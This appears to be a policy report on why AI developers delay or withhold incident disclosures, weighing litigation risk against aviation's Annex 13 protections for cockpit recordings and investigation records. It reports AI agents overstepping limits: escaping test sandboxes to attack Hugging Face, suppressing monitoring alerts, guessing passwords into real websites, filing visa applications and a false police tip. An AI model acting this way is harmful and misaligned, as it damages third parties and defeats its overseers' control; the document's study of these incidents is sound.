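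This testimony comes from a well-placed observer, but he or she names no company that followed a lawyer's advice not to share. The timing also suggests that fear of litigation isn't the complete explanation, since companies were already holding back in the database's first years, when few people had sued AI developers over injuries. Governments did not build the catalogues either, though nobody could sue them over a company's product. McGregor attributes that to politics, because collecting data that could increase powerful companies' liabilities means a fight with them.

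McGregor adds that many companies collect similar information under other names, such as user complaints, bug reports and flagged flaws. If so, fear of lawsuits may affect what companies call an incident, and whom they tell, more than whether their engineers learn from it. Bug reports seldom record that anyone got hurt, though plaintiffs can still request them in discovery.

McGregor also expects companies and governments to find security failures easier to share than other harms, because the security industry has exchanged information about vulnerabilities for decades. The disclosures of 2026 fit that expectation, since most of them concerned agents that got into computer systems. By contrast, the suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI in October allege that ChatGPT harmed children and encouraged people to hurt themselves or others. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling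 Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes these suits as coordinated. A developer's openness about security failures is therefore weak evidence of how open it would be about harms like these.

### Four incidents and how long they took to come out

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | July 2026 | Days later, from Hugging Face | Public announcement on 21 July |
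| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | About early August | The agency on 10 September, the public on 23 September |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' websites | May | About late July | The public on 18 September |
| An Anthropic model sends a false tip to the Philadelphia police | July | Late September | The police in early October, the public on 9 October |

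The August date and Google's July date in the table are estimates, counted back from the disclosures. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month before telling Australia and that Google waited nearly two months before telling the public.

According to California's later complaint, about 1,200 agents used a message board, and roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. They took about 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The agents got into five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

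OpenAI announced the attack quickly, but it could hardly have stayed silent because the victim already knew. Its later conduct is better evidence of whether fear of litigation influenced what it disclosed. In early August, 15 state attorneys general ordered the company to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). A company that receives such a letter has to expect a lawsuit. OpenAI nevertheless published a report on 26 August acknowledging that its experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and had compromised parts of its own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. It also let METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigate. If fear of litigation had governed the decision, OpenAI's lawyers would presumably have prevented the publication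 of both the report and METR's account.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) dates the access to 18 June and the notice to 10 September, 84 days later. If OpenAI knew about the breach for about a month before giving notice, it was unaware of it for the first seven or eight weeks, and only the last month could reflect a decision to wait.

OpenAI says it waited that month to complete its internal investigation, and has since conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its explanation is believable, because a company may need time to learn whether an agent read public statistics or private files. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. But an unfinished investigation does not explain why the notice went to a general public inbox. Embarrassment so soon after Hugging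 Face could explain some of the delay. Even if OpenAI's stated reason is true, fear of lawsuits could also have contributed, since lawyers often want the facts settled before a client commits to a version of events.

The Australian government was also slow to disclose the breach, which shows that an organisation can delay sharing bad news it did not cause. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach at the United Nations 13 days after OpenAI's email, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays and worries in Canberra.

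In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation. An American plaintiff could offer that admission as evidence. But several Australian states stop courts from treating an apology as an admission of fault in negligence cases, so apologising there carried less legal risk than it would have in the United States.

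Google's Gemini carried out the intrusions during a test conducted by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models' hacking skills. It found information online and guessed credentials for three websites that it mistakenly treated as part of the exercise. In one case it kept guessing passwords until it got in, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Google did not disclose the intrusions until the *Wall Street Journal* approached it.

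Google's stated reason was that the episode was not misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what its developers intended. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), the company called it "mistaken identity". Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said the model had stopped in all three cases and "acted appropriately".

The dispute is over what counts as an incident, and Google defines the term narrowly. According to Hoefer's summary, the federal guidance of October 2026 defines a control incident as one in which an agent took significant uninstructed actions that compromised the limits its operator had set. Under that definition, Gemini's actions might still count as an incident even if it was mistaken about whose website it was, though Google made its choice before the guidance appeared.

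Google also had a reputation to protect. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes that it had been one of the only AI labs without a disclosed security lapse. Most of its competitors had already disclosed one, which is evidence against the idea that AI developers generally stay silent. Legal caution may still have played a part. Three companies might have had claims, and describing the incident as "mistaken identity" could help a defendant because the main federal hacking law requires intent. However, no public evidence shows that lawyers made the decision.

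The Philadelphia police objected to a delay of about two months, but most of that time passed before Anthropic detected the tip. The police heard within a couple of weeks of detection at most. Late detection is a credible explanation for delayed disclosure across the industry. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test.

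Anthropic also disclosed other episodes in October. In one, a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Hoefer says that Anthropic itself reported this to the government, and there is no sign that officials had traced the applications to an AI model.

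These are the best examples of a developer volunteering incidents that it might have kept quiet. But they left little damage to sue over, because the State Department processed none of the applications and said the model had not compromised its systems. Anthropic also had another reason to be open. It filed to sell shares to the public that same month, and investors can sue a company that hides bad news from them, so legal risk sometimes favours disclosure.

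None of the three companies has publicly blamed a delay on fear of lawsuits. This is only weak evidence that such fear played no part, because a company with that motive would have no reason to disclose it.

### The incidents OpenAI did not publish

California's investigation gives a rare view of incidents that a company had not disclosed. According to the complaint, as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to the state but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. More than 50, or about two-thirds, had therefore stayed private.

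That number is the strongest evidence for those who believe that developers hold back, but it does not show why the incidents went unpublished. Many may have been trivial, such as an agent reaching a blocked website and doing nothing there. Several may have had the same cause, so that one published account covered the lesson. OpenAI may still have been investigating some. Others may have involved a security hole it had not yet closed, or training methods it wanted to keep from competitors. Some might have embarrassed the company or helped a plaintiff. In the parts of its statement on the lawsuit that Boone quotes, OpenAI calls its response to the Hugging Face attack "extensive and transparent" but does not explain the gap.

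A list of the unpublished incidents would help distinguish between these explanations. Fear of litigation explains little if nearly all of the incidents ended inside OpenAI's own network, because nobody else would have had a reason to sue, but it becomes much more plausible if a dozen involved outside companies that still do not know what happened to them. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about the full set. The company says it has engaged constructively with the state and will continue to do so.

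### What California is punishing

Bonta's complaint accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The alleged wrongs are poor safeguards and misleading assurances about them, not the publication of an incident report. Still, a developer deciding whether to publish a report will want to know how much the state's case relies on information OpenAI voluntarily disclosed.

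The state's complaint appears to draw heavily on OpenAI's disclosures. The company's own publications supply the warnings about AI-powered hacking, the promises of secure sandboxes and constant oversight, and the October admission that agents could suppress monitoring alerts. The state also wants the court to judge OpenAI by the company's own standards, alleging that it failed to set up the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, a public policy on dangerous capabilities. The state's figures for the number of agents involved match those in METR's investigation, which OpenAI had allowed.

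Subpoenaed material seems to have contributed much less. Bonta served an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later, alleging that OpenAI had "failed to substantially comply". The main fact attributed to OpenAI's dealings with investigators is the count of more than 80 lost agents. The state pleaded its case largely without the company's internal email, but can now request it in discovery.

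Florida's earlier suit shows why public statements are useful at this stage. The Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge of OpenAI's public statements and alleges everything else "upon information and belief", meaning the state believes it but has no direct knowledge of it.

The October report on monitoring is probably the clearest example of openness that hurt OpenAI. Outsiders could not easily have discovered that agents were disabling alerts on the company's internal systems. OpenAI published the finding within days of receiving California's subpoena, when it had every reason to expect hostile scrutiny. Six weeks later, the finding was in the complaint.

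Elsewhere in the complaint, Bonta faults OpenAI for disclosing too little for others to analyse and prevent such incidents, and contrasts the 27 incidents it published with the 80 it admitted to. Publishing all 80 would have removed that contrast and weakened the claim that OpenAI misled the public, but it would also have given the state more than 50 further examples of poor containment.

The penalties suggest which of these matters more. The state wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation. If the court counted every loss of control as one violation, the total for 80 would be

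80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts decide case by case what counts as a violation, and they have sometimes counted every person who received a misleading statement. If a court found that the company's assurances had misled a million Californians, the maximum would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. On these figures the expensive mistake is to promise safety and then conceal evidence to the contrary. That makes the suit mainly an attack on selective disclosure, in which disclosures serve as evidence.

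A developer's lawyer could conclude from this that the company should publish incidents fully, so that nobody can call its safety claims deceptive, or that it should publish fewer claims and fewer incidents. Publishing less may be difficult for a company with a large consumer business, which needs people to trust its safety promises, but would be easier for one that sells quietly to other businesses.

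Most of the openness described here came before California sued on 16 November, so it reflects what developers then expected from the courts. It can't show how they will behave now that they have seen a lawsuit. The EU AI Office's investigation, which followed OpenAI's own report to it, makes their behaviour even harder to predict.

### What lawyers did to data-breach investigations

The closest direct evidence comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than 60 interviews with people who deal with hacked companies, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. It examines what happens to an investigation when lawyers run it to keep its findings from plaintiffs.

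They found that lawyers often told forensic firms not to recommend improvements to the client's defences. Lawyers also restricted direct contact between the investigators and the client's staff, and limited who inside the company could read the conclusions. Some insisted on a forensic firm that did not know the client's network, because work by a firm already on contract would look like ordinary business. Insurers, which could have compared hundreds of breaches to learn which precautions work, often could not get the reports.

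A court decision in 2020 gave lawyers more reason to work this way. In 2019 Capital One, an American bank, discovered that a hacker had taken data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Its law firm hired Mandiant, a cybersecurity company, to investigate. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report, but the bank claimed that the report was protected as work product.

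A federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered a bank to hand over Mandiant's report on a breach. Mandiant was already under contract to do much the same work before the breach, and the bank first paid for the investigation from a budget for business expenses. The report had gone to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm. The bank could not show that the report would have been different without the threat of a lawsuit. A district judge upheld the order a month later.

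Lawyers had been directing breach investigations for years before the Capital One case, and they learned from it which details to change. A careful lawyer could now use a separate contract, pay from the legal budget, show the findings to fewer people, and perhaps ask the investigators not to write a report. Each step strengthens the claim that the findings are legally protected from disclosure, but makes it harder for engineers to learn from the breach.

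The study has limits as evidence about AI. Interviews can show that a practice exists and why people follow it, but not how common it is. Forensic investigators may resent working under lawyers and describe them unkindly. A hacked company is partly a victim, whereas a developer whose agent attacks somebody else is closer to being the hacker, which should make the developer's lawyers even more cautious.

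Breached companies kept notifying their customers because state laws required it, but their written explanations of the cause became less detailed. AI developers seem to face a similar pressure, judging by McGregor's advice to work through in-house counsel. So far, the evidence that fear of litigation makes companies write less about an incident is stronger than the evidence that it stops them from admitting one.

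The study also shows that the conditions attached to a legal protection can cause harm, which matters to anyone designing a new one. Companies were trying to preserve existing protections, privilege and work product, which favor involving lawyers and restricting who can read the analysis, so they did both. The "sole purpose" clause in the AI Incident Reporting Act would encourage similar habits. A law that protected an analysis however widely the company's engineers used it would avoid this, but it would also keep more evidence from plaintiffs.

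### Whether a report can protect its author

Some supporters of incident reporting think lawyers are wrong about whether disclosure or silence carries more risk. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a disagreement between Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national AI incident database, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

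Thierer said that such reporting could open companies to litigation, and that a proposal with this effect would have little chance of becoming policy. Jeanmarie replied that a well-designed system reduces the risk, because a company that gets sued must show that it acted reasonably. A company that has taken part in industry-wide monitoring, learned from other companies' incidents and made improvements has documents to prove it.

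Whether a report hurts or helps a developer in court may depend on the lawsuit. A report is most dangerous in a suit over the incident it describes, but it can help in a suit over a later incident if the developer fixed the problem. For example, a developer might report in March that an agent got out through an open network route, close every similar route by April, and be sued in September after another agent escapes by an entirely new method. The March report and the April repairs would help it argue that it takes reasonable care. If it had closed only the reported route and the second agent had used a similar one, the same report would prove that it knew of the danger.

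Receiving reports also carries more legal risk for a company than Jeanmarie's argument first suggests. Once every member has received a database warning about open escape routes, a member that ignores it can't call an escape unforeseeable. Only companies that act on the reports gain legally. This encourages safety, but it also gives careless companies a reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme. And if Congress adopted strict liability, as the CLAIM Act proposes, most of the legal benefit Jeanmarie describes would disappear.

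Neither of them offered data, but OpenAI's experience so far gives some support to each. Its spokesperson has cited its technical and independent reports as proof of good faith, and Albanese said the company had been constructive and open since the Australian breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). Bonta, however, read the same kind of material and called it self-serving.

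### When silence pays

A simple model helps to show how these pressures combine. A developer discovers an incident that nobody else knows about. Let

- L be what the incident will cost in damages, penalties and legal fees if it comes out
- B be what the developer gains by disclosing it, such as the trust of customers and regulators
- K be the added cost if somebody else exposes the incident after the developer has concealed it
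- p be the chance that this happens.

Disclosure costs L − B. Silence costs nothing if the secret holds and L + K if it does not, so its expected cost is p(L + K). Disclosure is cheaper when

p > (L − B) / (L + K).

In an invented example where L is $40 million, K is $60 million and B is $2 million, disclosure costs $38 million. It pays if p is greater than 38/100, or 0.38.

A developer gains little from disclosing an incident because much of the benefit goes to others, including other developers. McGregor told Bloomberg Government that without good safety statistics, the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one.

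When p is close to 1, as it was after the Hugging Face attack, silence would cost about $100 million and disclosure $38 million, so no shield is needed to get that report. Ben Colman, who runs a deepfake-detection company, told Bloomberg Government that cybersecurity problems tend to become public eventually. If that also holds for AI agents that enter other people's systems, developers should disclose most such incidents out of self-interest. It is less likely to hold for an agent that misbehaves only on its developer's own computers.

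Legislators can change the calculation in several ways:

| Change in the law | Calculation | Disclosure pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38/100 | 0.38 |
| Shield cuts L to $25 million, for developers that report | 23/100 | 0.23 |
| Shield cuts L to $25 million, whether or not the developer reports | 23/85 | 0.27 |
| Penalties double K to $120 million | 38/160 | 0.24 |
| Shield for developers that report, and K doubled | 23/160 | 0.14 |

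A shield for reporters and a doubled penalty for concealment have almost the same effect on disclosure, but different people pay for them. Suppose there are 100 such incidents, with chances of exposure spread evenly from 0 to 1. Without either change, developers disclose 62. With the shield, they disclose 77, but they also save $15 million on each of the 62 they would have disclosed anyway, a total of $930 million, much of which would otherwise have gone to victims. With K doubled, they disclose 76 and get no discount for reporting.

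On these numbers the penalty looks like the better option, but it is harder to apply correctly because a court has to distinguish concealment from late detection. If a court had treated the whole delay over the Philadelphia tip as concealment, it would have punished Anthropic mostly for weak monitoring. That might improve monitoring, but it would give a company no extra reason to report what it finds.

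A heavy penalty can also discourage a developer that has already delayed disclosure from coming forward. After a month of silence, an employee may want to report the incident, and the company's lawyer may answer that the penalty for concealment already applies. A legislature could set a much lower penalty for late disclosure than for an incident that somebody else exposes. OpenAI's notice to Australia was late and clumsy, but the government was still better off for having received it.

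Disclosure is hardest to encourage for incidents that outsiders are unlikely to discover. At p = 0.1, silence has an expected cost of only $10 million. To make disclosure cheaper than silence, a shield alone would have to cut L from $40 million to less than $12 million, which is close to immunity. A penalty alone would have to raise K from $60 million to more than $340 million. At the original figures, raising p from 0.1 to 0.4 would also be enough, and victims would keep all of their rights. Whistleblower protections and outside audits raise p, as did the investigation in which California learned of more than 50 incidents that OpenAI had not published.

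## ICAO Annex 13 and the protection of cockpit recordings

An independent investigation can establish what went wrong even if the company involved would rather say little. But witnesses may be guarded if a plaintiff or prosecutor can later use their answers. People who argue for shielding AI incident reports most often cite aviation's approach to this problem as a precedent. The international rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, writes and revises them.

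Annex 13's protections exist to keep people talking to investigators after a crash. They don't need to encourage airlines to disclose the crash itself, because an airline can't hide one. An AI developer may be the only one who has noticed an incident, so legal protection would need to encourage the developer to disclose it in the first place.

### What Annex 13 covers

Under paragraph 3.1, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Desjardin (2020) adds in *ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records* that investigators must be independent of the authorities that license pilots and airlines, and must work separately from any proceedings over blame. ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016) warns that a causal factor in a safety investigation need not be a cause in the legal sense. For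 example, if brighter runway lights would have made a crash less likely, investigators should report that, even if nobody had a duty to install them.

Under paragraph 5.12, the state conducting an investigation may not release its records for purposes other than investigation unless an authority it has designated finds that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to that investigation or future ones. Cockpit voice and image recordings and their transcripts have the strongest protection, which starts when the accident happens and applies no matter who holds the recording.

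The paragraph covers other records only while they are in the investigators' custody or control:

- statements that witnesses gave to the investigators
- communications between people involved in operating the aircraft
- medical and private information
- air traffic control recordings
- the investigators' analysis and opinions
- drafts of the final report.

A plaintiff who wants the air traffic control tape must pass the test in paragraph 5.12 to get it from the investigators, but can also ask the air traffic control service for it. The annex directs states to refer people to the original source where possible, and recommends that investigators keep only copies so that the source still has the original to hand over. Paragraph 5.12 doesn't cover the published final report or data from the flight data recorder, which logs measurements such as speed and altitude.

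Annex 13 provides much narrower protection than Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, which covers even the developer's own copy of its report. Apart from cockpit recordings, Annex 13 mostly protects what a public investigator has gathered or written, and the company's files remain subject to the ordinary rules of discovery.

ICAO's *Amendment No. 11 to the International Standards and Recommended Practices* (2006) listed cockpit recordings together with witness statements and all other protected records, and let each state's authority for the administration of justice decide whether to release them. The version that ICAO's council adopted in February 2016 separates cockpit recordings from the rest and strengthens their protection by barring the public release of their sound and images. It restricts the use of protected records as well as their disclosure. States may now designate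 different authorities for different requests, such as a court for lawsuits and an administrative body for requests from journalists. The revision also made clear that plaintiffs could seek records other than cockpit recordings elsewhere.

### Weighing a request

The 2016 revision also added Appendix 2, which contains the balancing test, meaning the procedure for deciding whether the benefit of release outweighs the harm to future safety investigations. ICAO's manual divides the work into six steps:

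1. Identify the public interest in release, such as a fair trial, access to government information or urgent action by a safety regulator. Public curiosity alone generally doesn't justify release.
2. Check that paragraph 5.12 covers the record.
3. Send the requester to the original source if the record is available there.
4. If the requester wants the record for legal or disciplinary proceedings, confirm that they involve a significant disputed fact that nobody can determine without it.
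5. Weigh the arguments for release against the likely harm to investigations.
6. Write down the reasons so that later decisions can follow them.

Courts can reject many weak requests at the fourth step. For example, if both sides agree that the plane landed too fast, a court doesn't need the pilots' conversation to prove it.

For the fifth step, Appendix 2 lists nine factors. The authority considers why the record exists, how the requester would use it, how sensitive it is, whom release would harm and whether those people consent. It also considers whether a summary or an anonymous version would be enough, whether safeguards could stop the record from spreading, and whether someone's life or health urgently depends on it. The last factor is whether the record suggests gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal intent. The authority can read the record before deciding, so a plaintiff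 does not have to prove recklessness before seeing the evidence of it.

The appendix assigns no weights to the factors. The hardest judgement is how much a release would discourage future witnesses. ICAO suggests that the authority consult past cases and concerns stated by people in the industry, but people who might be sued have an incentive to express concern. The manual supports its own prediction with a principle from a psychology textbook that people tend not to repeat behaviour that had unpleasant results. The principle is plausible, but a judge can't use it to estimate how many witnesses would stay silent.

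Witnesses also need some idea of what will happen to their statements, which a case-by-case test makes hard to predict. ICAO tries to help by collecting decisions from around the world, but its online list contains 21, from only six countries.

### How far states follow the rules

A state can depart from an ICAO standard, but Article 38 of the Chicago Convention requires it to notify ICAO of the difference. Many states have not put the protection into law. According to Desjardin, ICAO's audits showed that by October 2020 worldwide implementation was about 49 percent for legislation preventing the disclosure of cockpit recordings, and about 42 percent for arrangements that keep safety investigations separate from judicial ones while the two authorities cooperate.

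The annex also leaves states considerable discretion over the final report. ICAO recommends that states consider keeping the report's analysis, conclusions and recommendations out of liability proceedings, or excluding the whole report. A legislature can also perform the balancing test itself by deciding in advance how courts should treat a whole category of records. The United States has done much of this by statute.

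### What an American judge does with a cockpit recording

The United States began requiring cockpit voice recorders in 1964. According to ICAO's manual, commenters on the proposed rule insisted that the recordings should serve only accident investigation. In return for pilots' acceptance of the recorders, the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, agreed not to use the recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences, but noted that it could not bind the courts.

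Congress later added its own protections. Section 1114(c) of Title 49 of the US Code bars the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, from publishing cockpit recordings. The board does publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident, usually at a public hearing or when it releases most of its factual reports.

Section 1154(a), in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, governs what a party to a lawsuit can get. Suppose that an injured passenger sues an airline over a botched landing. The published transcript shows that the captain noticed the plane was too low eight seconds before impact. The passenger's lawyer suspects that the first officer had given a warning earlier, and asks for the recording. The judge then works through these questions:

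1. Is the published transcript enough for a fair trial? If it already includes the first officer's warning, the request fails.
2. If not, does the recording fill the gap? The judge listens to it in private. If the first officer said nothing earlier, or the two pilots were discussing hotels, the lawyer never hears it.
3. Does the passenger need the recording for a fair trial? The judge must find that it is necessary, as well as that the public material is insufficient.
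4. Who may hear it? If the judge allows discovery, a protective order must confine the recording to the case and to people who need it there.
5. How can the jury hear it? The court may admit the recording as evidence only under seal, so that nobody can use it for anything else.

A judge must use the recording itself if it is available, and may order the release of the transcript's unpublished parts, or ask to read them, only if the recording is unavailable.

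A strict test does not always keep evidence secret. When the U.S. government prosecuted Zacarias Moussaoui over the attacks of 11 September 2001, it relied on section 1154 in its *Government's Motion for Protective Order Regarding Cockpit Voice Recorders*. The defence already had copies of the recording from Flight 93, one of the hijacked planes. In *United States of America v. Zacarias Moussaoui*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia allowed prosecutors to play the recording to the jury.

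Congress gave judges no balancing test for the NTSB's own reports. Section 1154(b) bars any part of a board report from being admitted into evidence or used in a damages suit over a matter the report mentions, and the rule dates back to at least 1958. The board's regulations, at 49 CFR 835.2, distinguish these reports, which contain the board's conclusions, from its investigators' factual reports, which courts may admit. In the passenger's case, a court could admit a factual report that the plane crossed the airport boundary at 90 feet, but not the board's conclusion that the captain's inattention probably caused the crash. The passenger could still hire an expert to draw the same conclusion from the factual report.

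An AI law could separate facts from opinions in the same way. A public investigator might establish that an agent used an open network route and that engineers had flagged it 23 days earlier. The victim would have access to both facts, but the investigator's opinion on why managers ignored the warning would not be admissible in the victim's lawsuit. The victim would have help finding the facts but would still have to pay an expert to interpret them.

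### The Halifax recording

Canada leaves judges more discretion. In March 2015, an Air Canada flight from Toronto with 133 passengers and five crew landed 740 feet short of the runway in Halifax, in wind and snow. Twenty-five people went to local hospitals. Some passengers brought a class action against the airline, its pilots, Airbus, the airport and others.

Airbus asked for the cockpit recording. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada had the only copy and had already used it for its public report. The board, the airline and the pilots objected. Under Canadian law, the recording stays secret unless a court finds that the proper administration of justice outweighs the privilege, so Airbus had to justify an exception.

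When questioned in the lawsuit, the pilots could not remember whether they had received weather updates, or whether they had discussed using another runway or diverting after learning that visibility had worsened. Airbus put these gaps in a chart beside passages from the board's report. The judge listened to the recording in private, concluded that no other source could fill the important gaps, and ordered the recording released on strict conditions. Commercial Litigation Blog reports that only the parties and their lawyers, experts, consultants and insurers could receive it, and that the order required its destruction after the case.

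The Supreme Court of Canada upheld this by seven votes to two in *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll‑Byrne* (2022). The majority held that relevance and reliability alone don't justify disclosing a recording, since recordings nearly always have both. A judge must consider how much the missing information matters and whether it can be obtained another way, for instance by using the board's report to refresh the pilots' memories. The judge must weigh these factors against the pilots' privacy and the safety benefit of letting them talk freely in the cockpit.

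The board also argued that pilots might erase recordings if courts released them routinely. Its representative described several cases in which pilots may have erased or overwritten data, though it was unclear whether they had done so on purpose. The board added that crews in New Zealand may have switched off recorders after a court ruling. The majority refused to count this in favour of secrecy, reasoning that the law should not grant a privilege on the ground that people would otherwise break the law. It accepted that pilots might speak less freely, but warned against exaggerating the effect of a small chance of court-ordered disclosure.

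The two dissenting judges would have sent the request to a different judge. They thought the first judge had wrongly given weight to the case being a class action, and had sought complete evidence instead of necessary evidence. They also thought the board should have had a chance to explain the recording's contents in private.

The judge ordered the recording's release in December 2019, and the Supreme Court ruled in November 2022, more than seven years after the landing. The passengers complained that the board's appeals had held up their case for over two years. In an AI case, the model could be retired during a delay of that length.

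### A published report and a cockpit film in England

An English case tested whether a court may use the final report. In May 2011 a Tiger Moth biplane crashed, killing the passenger, Orlando Rogers, and seriously injuring the pilot, Scott Hoyle. Kingsley Napley's *Case update* (2014) recounts that Rogers's mother and sister sued Hoyle for negligence. They wanted to rely on the report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), which contained both facts and opinions.

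In *Rogers & Anor v Hoyle*, the judge, Leggatt (2013), admitted the report as evidence. Hoyle appealed, and the Department for Transport and the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, intervened to argue that using the report in court would harm future investigations. The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in March 2014. HFW's *Landmark English Court of Appeal decision* (2014) explains that the report could serve as evidence of the facts and as expert opinion.

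Paragraph 5.12 protects drafts but not the published version, so it could not have kept the report out of evidence. England also had no equivalent of section 1154(b), so the family could use conclusions that an American court would have excluded. The law firm CMS called the ruling a departure from the industry's understanding of the AAIB's role, and thought it was too early to know whether witnesses would become less willing to come forward. ICAO refers to the case in its manual when it argues that legislation could limit the use of final reports in court.

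The Shoreham air show case, *Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport* (2016), concerned records that the AAIB had not published. In August 2015 a Hawker Hunter jet crashed onto a busy road during a display, killing 11 people. The pilot survived, and the police were considering a prosecution. They asked the High Court for his statements to the AAIB, the investigators' test results, and film from cockpit cameras.

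The court released only the film. It thought that handing over the statements would discourage others from speaking candidly to investigators. It would also have been unfair to the pilot, because the AAIB can compel people to answer its questions while a suspect can refuse to answer the police. The police did not need the test results because they could commission tests of their own. The cameras had been installed privately for leisure and commercial use, and the safety rules did not require them, so releasing the film was unlikely to deprive investigators of similar evidence in future.

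A jury acquitted the pilot of manslaughter in 2019. Three years later the High Court refused to give the coroner protected material from the AAIB's investigation, including the film that had been disclosed for the prosecution, because there was no credible evidence that the investigation had been incomplete or flawed.

The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, suggested that prosecutors should get safety information only if they show that a fair trial is impossible without it. The Dutch pilots' association objected, in a letter the foundation published as *Protect the Data*, that courts should never use flight recorder information in criminal cases.

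### What passengers can recover without the evidence

Secrecy harms an injured airline passenger less than it would harm most victims of an AI incident. On international flights, the Montreal Convention of 1999 requires the airline to pay for death or bodily injury in an accident on board, whether or not it was at fault. This no-fault liability covers damages of up to 151,880 special drawing rights (an International Monetary Fund unit valued from a basket of currencies) per passenger, or a little over $200,000. The airline can pay less if the passenger's own negligence contributed to the injury.

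The airline can escape liability above that sum only by proving that it was not negligent or that somebody else was solely to blame. Suppose a hard landing causes a passenger $500,000 of harm. The passenger can recover about $200,000 without any evidence about what happened in the cockpit. The airline also owes the other $300,000 unless it proves one of those defences. Because the burden of proof is on the airline, it may be the party that most needs the cockpit recording if nobody can obtain it.

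In the invented sandbox incident, the outside company would have no such protection. If it sued for negligence, it would have to prove the developer's carelessness to recover anything, so a missing record would normally favor the developer. Congress could change this without adopting strict liability. It could let developers keep their analysis secret but require those that do to prove they took reasonable care.

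But the Montreal Convention did little for most of the people in the cases above. The Halifax flight was domestic, though the Convention can cover passengers connecting from abroad. Rogers was on a private flight, and the Shoreham victims were on the ground. The Convention also governs only claims against airlines, so a manufacturer such as Airbus still has to litigate fault as usual.

The victims on the ground at Shoreham are the closest parallel to a company whose servers are attacked by someone else's AI agent, because they had no dealings with the aircraft's operator. Britain's Civil Aviation Act 1982 generally makes an aircraft's owner pay for injury and damage on the ground without proof of negligence. So where aviation law keeps evidence secret, a separate rule often compensates the injured. An AI disclosure law that copied only the secrecy would leave AI victims worse off than many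 of their counterparts in aviation.

### Which AI records resemble a cockpit recording

Annex 13 also depends on a public investigator. The United States has no such body for AI, though Dixon and Frase have proposed one. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, but as a private evaluator working with OpenAI's permission. If Congress created an AI investigator with Annex 13's protections, its records would compare with aviation's roughly as follows.

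| AI record | Closest aviation record | Protection under Annex 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent logs, such as commands and network connections | Flight data recorder | None |
| A model's reasoning traces | Partly a cockpit voice recording | Unclear |
| Engineers' messages while running the agent | Communications between people operating the aircraft | Only in the investigator's hands |
| Staff interviews with the investigator | Witness statements | Only in the investigator's hands |
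| The investigator's analysis | Analysis and opinions | Only in the investigator's hands |
| The developer's own root-cause report | An airline's internal investigation | None as such |

Agent logs are the easiest to classify. They record what a system did and when, as a flight data recorder does, and they contain little that would embarrass an engineer. By analogy with Annex 13, a plaintiff should be able to get them. The Canadian board held the only copy of the Halifax recording, but agent logs are easy to copy, so an investigator need never hold the only one. Logs from a product in use may contain customers' messages and files, but a court can redact those or limit who sees them.

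Staff interviews have the strongest claim to protection, especially if the investigator can compel answers. An engineer who explains why nobody closed the network route faces the same risk as a pilot who explains a bad landing. The plaintiff could not obtain the interview but could still question the engineer under oath and get the ticket of 10 April from the developer. Protecting interviews would therefore give individuals a reason to speak, and the company's existing records would remain available.

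Reasoning traces, the text some models produce while working through a task and before they act or answer, are harder to classify. Like a cockpit recording, a trace may show what came before a decision, such as why an agent looked for a way out of its sandbox.

Much of the case for keeping cockpit recordings secret doesn't apply to these traces. ICAO's 2006 guidance called for enhanced protection partly because pilots, unlike other professionals, have microphones in their workplace. A model has no private workplace conversations to protect and no relatives who would be distressed by a broadcast of its final words, and hearing about a lawsuit won't make it less candid.

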